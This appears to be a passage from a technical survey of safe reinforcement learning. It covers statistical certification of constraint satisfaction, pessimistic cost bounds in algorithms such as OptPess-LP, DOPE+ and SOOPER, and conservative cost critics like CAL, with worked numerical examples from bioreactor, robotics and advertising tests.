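With no failures, the equation reduces to $(1-\bar p)^n=\eta$. To show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of episodes are safe, $0.99^n$ must be at most 0.01, which requires 459 runs without a failure. (At 95% confidence it requires 299, one more than in Belzner and Wirsing's Bayesian test.) With 1,000 runs, up to two failures are acceptable. Three are too many, because a policy that violates the constraint in exactly 1% of episodes would have three or fewer failures with probability 1.007%, slightly above the 1% limit.

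A policy can meet the target and still fail the 99%-at-99% test. The table gives the chance of passing for true violation probabilities of 0.5% and 0.1%.

| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at 0.5% | Chance of passing at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 459 | 0 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 12% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 77 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A policy with half the allowed risk fails the shortest test, which has 459 runs, nine times out of ten. If the back-offs have to grow until a policy passes, some of the added caution is due to the small sample rather than the process. More simulated runs would fix this, and they are easy to produce.

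The number of runs needed also depends on the inequality. With Hoeffding's inequality, the same claim would take 23,026 runs without a failure instead of 459, because it ignores the fact that rare failures vary less than common ones. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), which uses Clopper–Pearson bounds for robot motion planning, includes a short proof that these bounds are never further from the measured failure rate than Hoeffding's.

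### Results on a simulated bioreactor

Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested their method on a simulated bioreactor, a vessel in which living cells make a valuable product. They aimed for 99% of runs to stay within every limit. Over 1,000 simulated trajectories, the policy trained without back-offs met all the limits in 51% of runs. The policy trained with back-offs met them in 100%, rounded to the nearest percent, but the final amount of product fell 2.4%, from 0.167 to 0.163.

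In a second case, the simulator was learned from only eight episodes of data. It was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a mean and a variance for each input, with more variance where data is scarce. Back-offs raised the share of safe runs from 24% to 97%, above the 95% target, while the final product fell about 10.5%, from 0.171 to 0.153.

The second loss is more than four times the first even though the target is looser, probably because eight episodes leave more uncertainty in the model. The simulated runs then spread out further, and the back-offs have to cover this uncertainty as well as the randomness of the reactor. Both losses are measured against policies that broke a limit in about half and about three quarters of their runs, respectively, and got some of their extra product by doing so. The losses relative to the best safe policy were not measured.

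The count bounds the violation probability of single episodes, and $\eta$ covers the chance that the count was lucky, but both statements are about the simulator. A million further runs would pin down how the policy behaves in a Gaussian process fitted to eight episodes and would add nothing about the reactor. (How large the difference can become in deployment is a separate question, taken up later.)

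Testing on a real plant instead is rarely practical. In the lutein process described below, a batch lasts six days, so 459 batches in one reactor would take seven and a half years.

Bloor and colleagues, two of whom helped develop these methods, also caution that process plants typically need limits that hold at every step, during both training and operation, while most constrained reinforcement learning provides statistical safety for the finished policy. Training in a simulator removes the danger of early mistakes, but a certificate for a fixed policy no longer applies once the policy starts learning again on the plant.

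### A margin from the model's own uncertainty

A learned simulator has errors, and a policy trained in it can exploit them by moving to states where the model predicts good results only because it has no data there. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) counters this with the variance of the Gaussian process. A penalty in the reward discourages the policy from entering high-variance states. The variance also sets the back-offs, through Cantelli's inequality, so finding them requires no initial round of simulation.

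Without scaling, those back-offs are enormous. The target was a violation probability of 0.1%, divided equally among three limits, and at that level Cantelli's inequality requires a back-off of about 55 standard deviations. The researchers therefore multiply each back-off by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen by Bayesian optimisation. With a factor below 1, the guarantee from Cantelli's inequality no longer holds, so the evidence for safety again comes from counting runs. The inequality only sets the shape of the margin, which is wider where the model is less certain.

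They also changed what the search optimises. The score is now roughly the expected reward multiplied by

$$e^{-c\,(F_{LB}-(1-\delta))^2},$$

with $c=1$ in the experiments. This brings reward into the choice of back-offs, but the safety term is weak. A policy certified at only 90% gives up about 1% of its score, so it would beat a policy that meets the 99.9% target if it earned 2% more reward. A larger $c$ would correct this, though Mowbray and colleagues warn that it makes the search harder. As it stands, the score does not enforce the target, and everything depends on the test of the policy that comes out.

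The test case was the production of lutein, a pigment, by microalgae, with one decision a day on light and nutrient supply. The Gaussian process was fitted to data from 32 batches. The trained policy met every limit in 500 runs of this model. It also met every limit in 500 runs of a set of differential equations that stood in for the real process, with parameters that varied by about 5%. The average objective was 15.29 on the model and 15.23 on the equations, so the model was accurate in this region.

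Two conventional controllers served as benchmarks. One followed a plan computed in advance from the exact equations without random variation. It reached an objective of 16.6 to 16.7 but met all the limits in only 5% to 7% of runs. The learned policy's objective was about 8% lower, but it met the limits more often. The other benchmark recomputed its plan every day. It met all the limits in 15% of runs, but its average objective was only 11.58, mostly because it often found no plan that satisfied the constraints. Both benchmarks ignored uncertainty, and the researchers acknowledge that controllers designed for random processes would have been stronger benchmarks. They also acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from that of the Gaussian process.

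Five hundred runs are also too few to support the claim. Even with no failures, they show with 99% confidence only that at least about 99.1% of episodes are safe. The target was 99.9%, which would take 4,603 runs without a failure. The paper reports the lower bound as 1.0, which must be rounded. The "real" process was also a simulation, and by the paper's account it varied less than such plants usually do. The policy may also do worse on batches that start in conditions unlike those in training.

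A related method applies the back-off to a learned predictor instead of the process limits. As Bloor and colleagues describe it, Pan and colleagues (2020) train a function to predict the largest future violation after each action, add a tunable back-off to the prediction, and let the agent choose only among actions whose adjusted prediction still satisfies the constraint. The predictor acts as a cost critic, and the back-off biases its predictions upward.

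### Picking one policy out of many

The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a policy chosen before the runs that test it, but the search for back-offs uses those same runs to help choose the policy. The search may test up to 18 candidates, made up of five starting policies and up to 13 more. Suppose all 18 violate slightly more than 1% of the time. Each has about a 1% chance of passing the 99% test by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is about 17%. The search would then return that policy and certify it at 99% confidence.

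The cleanest solution is to finish the search, freeze the policy, and test it on new runs. Then 459 clean runs give the intended guarantee, however many policies were tried during the search. High-confidence methods for language models use a held-out test for the same reason. The guarantee covers only one attempt, though, and no longer holds if the policy fails and the engineer keeps retraining and retesting until one passes.

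A policy that sits exactly at $\delta$ will almost always fail such a test, so training needs to aim lower. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* does this with a safety margin $\rho$. Training uses a limit of $\delta-2\rho$, and the fresh test is long enough that a candidate with a violation probability of at most $\delta-\rho$ passes as long as the test's confidence bounds hold. With $\delta$ at 5% and $\rho$ at 1%, the policy trains against a 3% limit and passes if its true violation rate is 4% or less. For a single constraint at 99% confidence, the formula for the test length gives about 106,000 episodes, which is practical only in a fast simulator. The test is this long partly because it uses a Hoeffding-type bound.

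Another repair is to divide the confidence error $\eta$ among the candidates. Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025) do this in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, for controllers that plan ahead with a simplified model of the plant. They compare $M$ controllers with different parameters, including back-offs, on $K$ performance measures, and require each bound to hold with a confidence error of $\eta/(MK)$. For 18 policies and one measure, the number of clean runs required rises from 459 to 746. This number grows with the logarithm of $M$, so 1,000 policies would need only 1,146.

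The engineer can test all the controllers on the same simulated scenarios, but only after fixing the list of controllers and before drawing the scenarios. Bayesian optimisation chooses each candidate using earlier results, so every candidate would need its own new set of simulated scenarios. The guarantee holds for each measure separately. If one measure is constraint violation and another is computing time, runs may do badly on at least one of them more often than the stated limit.

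Gracia and colleagues ran their controller on a Siemens industrial computer connected to a simulated stirred-tank reactor. This tests whether the hardware can do the calculations in time, which a pure software simulation cannot show, but the reactor's chemistry is still simulated.

Separate data sets can also keep the final margin out of model selection. In *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026), a policy for controlling a building's energy use receives the current tightening as an input. A validation set provides provisional values during training. After the final model is selected, a calibration set not used in the selection provides the values for deployment. Because the policy has learned to work with different amounts of tightening, the new values do not necessarily require retraining. The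 guarantee is narrower than the one for the bioreactor. It bounds the probability that the next control action and the resulting state are within their limits, but does not directly bound the probability for a whole day of actions.

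## Confidence bounds on cost in small environments

Simulator tests can certify a finished policy, but an agent without a simulator must learn in the real environment, where every policy it tries can do real damage. It therefore has to stay within budget while it is still learning. If the environment is small enough to list every state and action, pessimistic cost estimates provably ensure that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, every policy the agent runs, from the first episode to the last, has an expected cost within the budget.

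The proof uses the number of times $N$ that the agent has taken a given action in a given state. The average of the $N$ observed costs is typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not apply to the costs along a trajectory, applies here because repeated visits to the same state and action give independent draws of the cost. Adding the possible error to each average gives estimates that are very likely at least as high as the true costs. When they are, a policy that stays within the budget under these estimates also stays within it under the true costs.

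### Unknown costs, known dynamics

An early version of this idea assumes that the agent knows how its actions move it between states but not what each state costs. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a Mars rover whose engineers can model its movements but don't know which places are hazardous. Their algorithm, C-UCRL, adds a multiple of $1/\sqrt{N}$ to the measured cost of each state–action pair and caps the result at 1, the maximum possible cost. It raises the measured rewards in the same way, which makes rarely tried actions look more attractive. A linear program then finds the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is within the limit.

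Training runs in rounds. Round $k$ starts with $h$ steps under a safe baseline policy and continues with $(k-1)h$ steps under the newly computed policy. The baseline has to visit every state–action pair regularly so that all the counts keep growing, but its share of the steps shrinks with each round.

Reward lost during learning is usually measured by regret, the total shortfall compared with the best policy that respects the limit. Over $T$ steps, the regret of C-UCRL grows at most like $T^{3/4}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound on the average loss per step therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes about 16 times as many steps.

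The proof assumes that the linear program has a solution in every round. In the first round it may not, because the raised costs can all still be near 1. Zheng and Ratliff did not resolve this case and, in practice, ran the baseline until the program had a solution. In one of their tests, the agent had two actions, and the best policy took the higher-reward, higher-cost action 75% of the time. C-UCRL never took that action more than 75% of the time.

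### OptPess-LP, step by step

In 2021, Liu, Zhou and colleagues extended the method to unknown dynamics in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. Their proof also covers the start of learning. The algorithm, OptPess-LP, chooses a policy by linear programming, using optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. It must be given a strictly safe policy and that policy's expected cost $c_0$, which is below the budget $b$. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that a policy that does nothing will often work.

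Let there be $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $K$ episodes, with true rewards and costs between 0 and 1 at each step. Before each episode, the algorithm counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state at each step. From these counts it computes the average observed reward, the average observed cost $\hat c$, and how often each next state followed. A pair with $N$ visits gets the confidence radius

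$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}},\qquad Z=\ln\frac{16\,S^2AHK}{\eta}.$$

With probability at least $1-\eta$, every average reward, average cost and transition frequency is within its radius of the true value throughout training. The raised cost of the pair is

$$\bar c=\hat c+(1+HS)\,\beta .$$

The 1 in the brackets covers the error in the cost, and the much larger term $HS$ covers the error in the dynamics. Each of the $S$ next-state probabilities may be off by $\beta$, and landing in a different state can change the remaining cost of the episode by at most $H$.

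The algorithm keeps only the policies whose total raised cost, computed with the estimated dynamics, is at most $b$. Because the bounds hold for all state–action pairs at once, they also hold for every policy, so the algorithm can search the whole set for the best policy without weakening the guarantee. In the search for back-offs, by contrast, each additional candidate made it more likely that one would pass by chance.

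From this set, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, including the bonus. The bonus added to reward is larger than the one added to cost, because the raised cost estimates would otherwise keep the agent away from actions it has rarely tried.

At first, the raised costs may be so high that no policy qualifies. The agent therefore runs the known safe policy until that policy's raised cost falls below $(b+c_0)/2$, halfway between its true cost $c_0$ and the budget $b$. From then on, the set contains the safe policy and others close to it, and learning can begin.

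### How long the safe policy has to run

The formulas are explicit enough to work out an example. Take 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, $10^8$ episodes and a confidence error of 0.05. The budget is 5, and the safe policy has an expected cost of 3. Then

$$Z=\ln\frac{16\cdot 10^2\cdot 4\cdot 10\cdot 10^8}{0.05}=\ln(1.28\times 10^{14})\approx 32.48 .$$

The bonus at each step is $(1+10\cdot 10)\,\beta=101\,\beta$. Suppose that the safe policy goes through the same states with the same actions in every episode, so that after $N$ episodes each pair on its path has $N$ visits. This is the fastest case. If the cost estimates are accurate, the policy's raised cost is 3 plus ten of these bonuses, and learning starts when

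$$3+1010\sqrt{\frac{32.48}{N}}<4,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N>1010^2\times 32.48\approx 33.1\text{ million}.$$

| Episodes under the safe policy | Total bonus | Raised cost of the safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,756 | 5,759 |
| 10,000 | 57.6 | 60.6 |
| 1 million | 5.76 | 8.76 |
| 10 million | 1.82 | 4.82 |
| 33.1 million | 1.00 | 4.00 |

After a million episodes, the algorithm still assigns the safe policy a cost of 8.76, although the policy's true cost is 3. At ten seconds per episode on a real machine, the 33 million episodes would take more than ten years, and the agent would not have tried any new policy in that time.

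A policy that spreads its visits over more states needs more episodes. If it is equally likely to be in any of the 10 states at every step, each pair gets a tenth of the visits, and the requirement rises to about 331 million episodes. That is more than three times the training run, so the agent would use the safe policy throughout. Halving the gap between the budget and the safe policy's cost, from 2 to 1, quadruples the number of episodes needed.

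Learning is slow at first. The safe policy's raised cost is now just under 4, which leaves about 1 unit of the budget for experiments. An untried action has a bonus of about 576, so at first the agent can take such an action only at the last step of about one episode in 575. Each try lowers the action's bonus, so the agent can take it more often.

The proof requires these constants, and a practitioner could use smaller ones but would lose the theorem's guarantee. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) saw much the same behaviour as in the example when they implemented OptPess-LP for *DOPE*. The algorithm kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches, and the reward it lost grew in proportion to the number of episodes for a very long time.

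### What "zero violation" means here

Liu and colleagues prove that OptPess-LP has zero constraint violation with probability at least $1-\eta$. An episode counts as a violation if its policy's expected cost exceeds $b$, regardless of the episode's actual cost. The error probability $\eta$ covers the whole run, so in the example there is at most a 5% chance that any of the $10^8$ policies has an expected cost above $b$.

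Because the limit applies to average cost, single episodes can still go over budget. With the budget of 5, a policy that has a cost of 10 in half of its episodes and 0 in the other half has zero violation under the theorem's definition.

Some algorithms of this kind run policies that may be over budget. Stradi and colleagues describe one that chooses at random in each episode between the known safe policy and a more ambitious one. If the safe policy has an expected cost of 3, the ambitious one has 8, and the budget is 5, the algorithm can choose the ambitious policy with probability 40%, which makes the overall expected cost 5.

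To cap the violation probability at 5% with Markov's inequality, the agent would have to train against a cost budget of 0.25, which would exclude the safe policy because its cost is 3.

When the cost marks only a failure that ends the episode, zero violation does amount to a chance constraint, but the budget is then small, and so is the gap between it and the safe policy's expected cost. With a budget of 0.05 and a safe policy that fails in 1% of episodes, the same calculation gives more than 80 billion episodes before learning starts.

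### Moving the caution into the budget

For agents without a known safe policy, Liu and colleagues propose a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual. It requires only a known cost $c_0$, below the budget, that some policy achieves. The agent can't avoid all violations early on because it has no known safe policy to start from.

OptPess-PrimalDual subtracts the bonus from the measured cost instead of adding it, so it underestimates cost where data is scarce. This encourages exploration. All the caution comes from a margin $\varepsilon_k$ by which the algorithm reduces the budget in episode $k$. The margin is the same for every policy, so this is constraint tightening in its plainest form, with a margin that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$. After each episode, the Lagrange multiplier changes by the estimated cost plus the margin minus the budget:

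$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\tilde J_C(\pi_k)+\varepsilon_k-b\big),$$

where $\tilde J_C$ is the optimistic estimate of the average cost. Each policy update is a single backward pass through the steps of an episode, which takes less computation than a linear program.

Liu and colleagues prove that the total violation stays below a constant, however long training goes on. In the example, that constant is enormous. The printed formula for the margin is

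$$\varepsilon_k=\frac{5H^2\sqrt{S^3A}\,\big(\ln(k/\eta')+1\big)}{\sqrt{k\ln(k/\eta')}},\qquad \eta'=\frac{\eta}{16S^2AH},$$

and after $10^8$ episodes it still gives 18.6, nearly four times the budget. No policy can meet a negative budget, so the multiplier rises after every episode, and the policy update gives a unit of estimated cost thousands of times the weight of a unit of reward.

The proof does not restrict violations until the margin has fallen to half the gap between $b$ and $c_0$, which takes about 40 billion episodes here. An episode can exceed the budget by at most 5, so this part of the bound alone is about 200 billion. Over $10^8$ episodes, no agent can accumulate a violation of more than 500 million, so the theorem's bound does not limit violations in a run of this length.

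### When underspending cancels overspending

The constant bound for OptPess-PrimalDual also uses a more lenient measure of violation. There are two ways to add up violations over $K$ episodes:

$$\underbrace{\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-b\big)\Big)_+}_{\text{cancelling}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-b\big)_+}_{\text{non-cancelling}} ,$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. The cancelling measure adds up all the differences and takes the positive part at the end, so an episode below budget makes up for an earlier one above it. The non-cancelling measure counts only the episodes above budget.

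Suppose that the budget is 5 and an agent alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 8 and one with an expected cost of 2. After a million episodes, the cancelling measure is zero and the non-cancelling measure is 1.5 million. Lagrangian methods do tend to oscillate around the limit, so the example is not far-fetched. Stradi and colleagues object that avoiding a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash. The cancelling measure averages twice, over the possible outcomes of each policy and then over the policies themselves. (Papers also call the two measures "weak" and "strong", or "soft" and "hard".)

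OptPess-LP meets the stricter standard because each of its policies is within budget. The guarantee for OptPess-PrimalDual depends on cancellation across episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) explains that proofs of this type let the sum of the margins offset the sum of the errors. A single episode can still have an error much larger than its own margin.

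Their algorithm, FlexDOME, uses a margin that shrinks more slowly, so that from some point on it covers the error of each episode separately. It also adds two regularisation terms to the Lagrangian to damp oscillations, since an oscillating policy can violate the constraint despite a small margin. The non-cancelling violation then stays constant apart from logarithmic factors, even without a known safe policy. The drawback is a weaker bound on lost reward, which grows like $K^{5/6}$ instead of $\sqrt K$. For $10^8$ episodes, ignoring constants, the bound is 4.6 million instead of 10,000.

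Stradi and colleagues reach a constant non-cancelling violation in another way. Their agent first searches for a strictly safe policy over a limited number of episodes, with some violations, and then switches to an algorithm that stays within budget.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) also combines underestimated costs with a reduced budget. It still totals violations during learning in a way that lets episodes under budget cancel out episodes over budget. Its stronger guarantee, that the expected cost is within the budget with high probability, applies to the policy returned at the end.

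### Smaller bonuses

Most of the bonus in OptPess-LP covers the unknown dynamics, so later work has tried to shrink that part. OptPess-LP uses the same error bound for each of the $S$ next-state probabilities. DOPE, an algorithm by Bura and colleagues, uses a bound that depends on the probability itself, because the observed frequency of a rare transition varies less than that of a common one. DOPE also lets the agent plan with the most favourable dynamics consistent with the data, which offsets some of the pessimism about cost. Its bound on lost reward is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

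Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the regret bound by a further factor of $\sqrt H$ with DOPE+. Earlier proofs assume that the remaining cost could vary by as much as $H$ at every step, which gives a total variance of up to $H^3$ over $H$ steps. But the step-by-step changes in an episode's expected total cost add up to the variation in its actual total cost, which lies between 0 and $H$. The sum of the variances is therefore at most $2H^2$. Yu and colleagues also fixed a flaw in DOPE, whose bonus could grow as data came in even though the proof requires that it never grow.

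The table lists the bounds without logarithmic factors and smaller terms. For FlexDOME, it shows only the dependence on the number of episodes.

| Algorithm | Needs in advance | Expected cost during learning | Bound on lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-UCRL | Dynamics and a safe policy | Within the limit in every round | $T^{3/4}$ |
| OptPess-LP | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Within budget in every episode | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}\,/\,(b-c_0)$ |
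| OptPess-PrimalDual | A cost $c_0<b$ that some policy reaches | Constant violation, with cancellation | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}\,/\,(b-c_0)$ |
| DOPE | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Within budget in every episode | $H^3\sqrt{S^2AK}\,/\,(b-c_0)$ |
| DOPE+ | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Within budget in every episode | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}\,/\,(b-c_0)$ |
| FlexDOME | The slack | Nearly constant violation, without cancellation | $K^{5/6}$ |

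If the gap $b-c_0$ is proportional to the episode length, the bound for DOPE+ is within a factor of about $\sqrt S$ of the best any algorithm could achieve.

These statements apply to very long training runs. In the main part of the bonus, DOPE+ replaces a coefficient of $2H$ with $8\sqrt H$, which is smaller only for episodes of more than 16 steps. The bonus also has a term that shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ visits, but its coefficient is more than $10^4H^2S^2$ times a squared logarithm. In the example with 10 states and 10 steps, this term still adds about 750 to the estimated cost of each step after $10^8$ visits, although the true cost is at most 1. With the printed constants, DOPE+ would do worse than OptPess-LP in this example.

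Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a problem with three states and 30 steps, over 200,000 episodes and five runs. DOPE+ lost less reward, and neither algorithm violated the constraint. With the constants from the theorem, no policy would have fit the budget at any point in a run of that length, so the experiment presumably used smaller constants.

### Continuous states

Counting visits to each state doesn't work when the state is a position or a speed, because the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. It has to apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, which requires assumptions about how smoothly the environment behaves. One option is to assume a linear model, as *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) does. Its method keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, with a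 loss of reward that grows like $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) allow much more general dynamics in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm, SOOPER, replaces the counts with a learned model that predicts the next state and estimates the uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$ of that prediction after $n$ episodes. It replaces the known safe policy with a prior policy from a simulator or old data, which is cautious but not very good at the task.

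SOOPER first estimates what it would cost to hand control to the prior policy. It simulates the prior in the learned model and adds a penalty proportional to the uncertainty at every step:

$$\bar Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c_t+w\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big].$$

Here the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the prior policy. With a large enough weight $w$, this estimate exceeds the true expected cost with high probability. The penalty serves the same purpose as the $1/\sqrt N$ bonus, since it is large where there is little data and shrinks as more is collected.

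During an episode, the agent keeps track of its discounted cost so far. When the learned policy proposes an action, the agent adds to this total a discounted, pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy. If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action. For example, if the budget is 5 and the episode has already cost 2, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 2.5, but not one with an estimate of 3.5.

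OptPess-LP chooses a policy before the episode starts, while SOOPER checks at every step and becomes more cautious when early costs are high. Even so, the theorem bounds only the expected discounted cost, with probability at least $1-\eta$ for all episodes simultaneously. The remaining cost after a handover is still random, and the check accounts only for its average.

The learned policy trains inside the model, where a simulated run ends as soon as the prior would have to take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior would have earned from there. This gives the agent a reason to avoid handovers when it can safely do better, so ordinary reinforcement learning works without a Lagrange multiplier. A bonus for visiting uncertain states ensures that the model improves where improvement is needed. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average loss of reward per episode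 tends to zero.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The random disturbances at each step are independent and normally distributed.
- The dynamics, rewards, costs and model uncertainty change smoothly, and the agent knows how fast they can change.
- The dynamics belong to a family of functions defined by a kernel, a measure of similarity between states and actions, and the agent knows a bound on their complexity.
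- The true dynamics always lie within the model's stated uncertainty, with high probability.
- The prior policy is safe under every model that is plausible at the start. From every state, it also costs no more on average than the best safe policy would.

The last assumption is stronger than what OptPess-LP needs, which is a policy that is safe on average from the usual starting states. A prior that drives carefully on an empty road but handles a skid badly could meet OptPess-LP's requirement without satisfying the stronger assumption.

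The constants are again large. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, a maximum cost and kernel value of 1, and disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight $w$ is about 3,000 times the factor that scales the model's uncertainty. Even small uncertainty would then use up the budget and keep the prior in control.

Wendl and colleagues tested a version that uses an ensemble of neural networks and takes the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. This spread is not guaranteed to cover the true error, so the theorem does not apply directly to the experiments. In five simulated tasks, they trained the prior policies under altered dynamics and continued learning under the true ones. The tasks included a walking humanoid, a race car and a robot that must reach a goal among hazards. SOOPER was the only one of four methods that stayed within the cost limit throughout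 learning on all five. On each task, it earned about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit, or more.

It also stayed within the limit when it controlled a cart and pole from 64 × 64 pixel images, and when the prior came from a fixed set of 2 million recorded steps. Each cost in the simulated comparisons was the mean of 128 episodes, so the results show that average costs stayed low during learning but not how often a single episode went over budget.

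The last test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a target behind three tyres while the controller made 60 decisions per second. The prior came from a simple physics simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward, and the average measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. Wendl and colleagues name high-probability limits on particular states and learning from a single long run without resets as open problems.

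## Neural cost critics that err on the high side

An agent that works from camera images or joint angles usually estimates costs with a neural network, and no one has a usable bound on that network's error. SOOPER's experiments used the disagreement within an ensemble instead of a proven bound. Most practical methods similarly raise the cost estimates by a plausible rule, then test in experiments whether costs stay within the budget. The estimates need raising because ordinary training makes cost critics underestimate costs.

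### Why the estimates come out too low

Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions, each with a true future cost of 30, and the budget is 25. The critic's ten estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 4, so the critic is right on average. But a policy trained to reduce cost picks the action with the lowest estimate, and the lowest of ten such errors averages about −6.2. The chosen action therefore appears to cost about 23.8 on average, which is within the budget, while its true cost is 30.

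The same thing happens whenever training minimises a noisy estimate. If $Q(s,a)$ is the true future cost of action $a$ in state $s$ and $\epsilon_a$ is an error with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a\,(Q(s,a)+\epsilon_a)\big]\le \min_a Q(s,a).$$

A Lagrangian method minimises estimated cost whenever its multiplier is above zero, which is when the constraint matters. This pushes the policy towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Reward critics tend to overestimate instead, because the policy is trained to maximise their estimates. A common remedy for reward critics is to train two and use the lower estimate.

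Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions, so the policy cannot compare every action and pick the one with the lowest predicted cost. The policy update instead follows the critic's slope towards lower predicted cost, which moves the policy towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapts an earlier proof about reward critics to this case. The proof holds for small enough policy updates, provided the critic's estimates are not already too high on average.

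Bootstrapping then spreads the error. A critic's training target is usually the cost of the current step plus its own discounted estimate for the next one, $c+\gamma\,\hat Q(s',a')$, so an estimate that is too low in one state lowers the targets for the states before it. If every choice along the way lowers the estimate by a further $e$, the errors add up to about $e/(1-\gamma)$ over a long episode, or $100e$ with a discount factor of 0.99. For example, a budget of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps comes to about 2.5 after discounting, and an error of 0.01 per choice adds up to 1, or 40% of that limit.

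Gao and colleagues looked for this bias in two standard algorithms, CPO and the PID Lagrangian method. They compared the critics' estimates with average discounted costs over 1,000 episodes and found them consistently too low in several environments. Wu and colleagues found a severe underestimate in a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC), using 100 episodes for each comparison. SAC is an off-policy algorithm, meaning that it reuses data recorded under earlier policies. It therefore needs much less interaction with the environment, but its critic must estimate costs for actions that the old data covers poorly, so its errors are larger and the minimum falls further below the true cost.

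When the critic underestimates an action's cost, the error tends to correct itself because the agent takes the action and records the real cost. On a physical robot, though, taking the action may cause the accident the critic was meant to prevent. An overestimate can last much longer, since the agent avoids the action and collects no data about it.

### Adding the disagreement of several critics

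The algorithm by Wu and colleagues is called Conservative Augmented Lagrangian, or CAL. It trains $E$ cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights, and uses

$$\hat Q^{\text{high}}(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)+k\sqrt{\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}\big(\hat Q_i(s,a)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2},$$

where $\hat Q_i$ is the estimate of critic $i$ and $\bar Q$ is the mean of all the estimates. Suppose six critics predict costs of 18, 20, 21, 22, 24 and 27. Their mean is 22 and their standard deviation is about 2.9. With $k=0.5$ the raised estimate is 23.4, which is within a budget of 25. With $k=2$ it is 27.8, which is over.

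CAL uses the raised estimate to update both the policy and the multiplier.

On its own, the raised estimate makes training unsteady, because disagreement among networks fluctuates. CAL therefore adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian, a standard technique known as the augmented Lagrangian method. If $\hat J$ is the average raised estimate and $\nu$ the weight of the penalty, the policy update uses the multiplier

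$$\tilde\lambda=\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\nu(\hat J-b)\big)$$

in place of $\lambda$. With $\lambda=5$ and $\nu=10$, an estimate 0.3 above the limit raises the effective multiplier to 8 at once, and an estimate 0.3 below lowers it to 2. The ordinary multiplier would take many updates to move that far. The correction resembles the term that Stooke and colleagues added to react to the current violation.

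Wu and colleagues argue that the two parts reinforce each other. A steadier policy keeps visiting the same region, so data accumulates there and the critics' estimates converge. The raised estimate then falls towards the mean, and the policy recovers some of the reward lost to caution. In their plots for two tasks, disagreement between the critics shrank towards zero during training and the raised estimate approached the true cost. They also prove that, with a large enough $\nu$, the policy and multiplier change more slowly as they near a locally optimal policy. The proof treats training as continuous rather than as a series of steps.

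The experiments tested CAL on navigation and pushing tasks from Safety-Gym and on robots with a speed limit in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with six random seeds per task. CAL earned rewards comparable to those of the best on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh data, in far fewer steps. None of those methods met the cost limit on every task. With $k=0$, which removes the pessimism, violations rose sharply, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 the agent never settled on a policy within the limit. Without the squared penalty, reward and cost oscillated severely. Setting either $k$ or $\nu$ too high limited the reward.

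CAL also updates its networks far more often than most methods, usually 20 times per environment step. Wu and colleagues tested on two tasks whether this explained its advantage. More frequent updates raised the rewards of rival off-policy methods but did not bring their costs under control.

### The advertising deployment

A larger test took place on a commercial advertising platform, where advertisers set a target return on investment and an automated policy bids for slots on their behalf. The policy should maximise total payments while meeting every advertiser's target. The trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bids over four weeks. The policy could change only once a week, so a bad update would stay in use for seven days. Advertisers switched among policies trained by different algorithms so that differences between advertisers would not distort the comparison.

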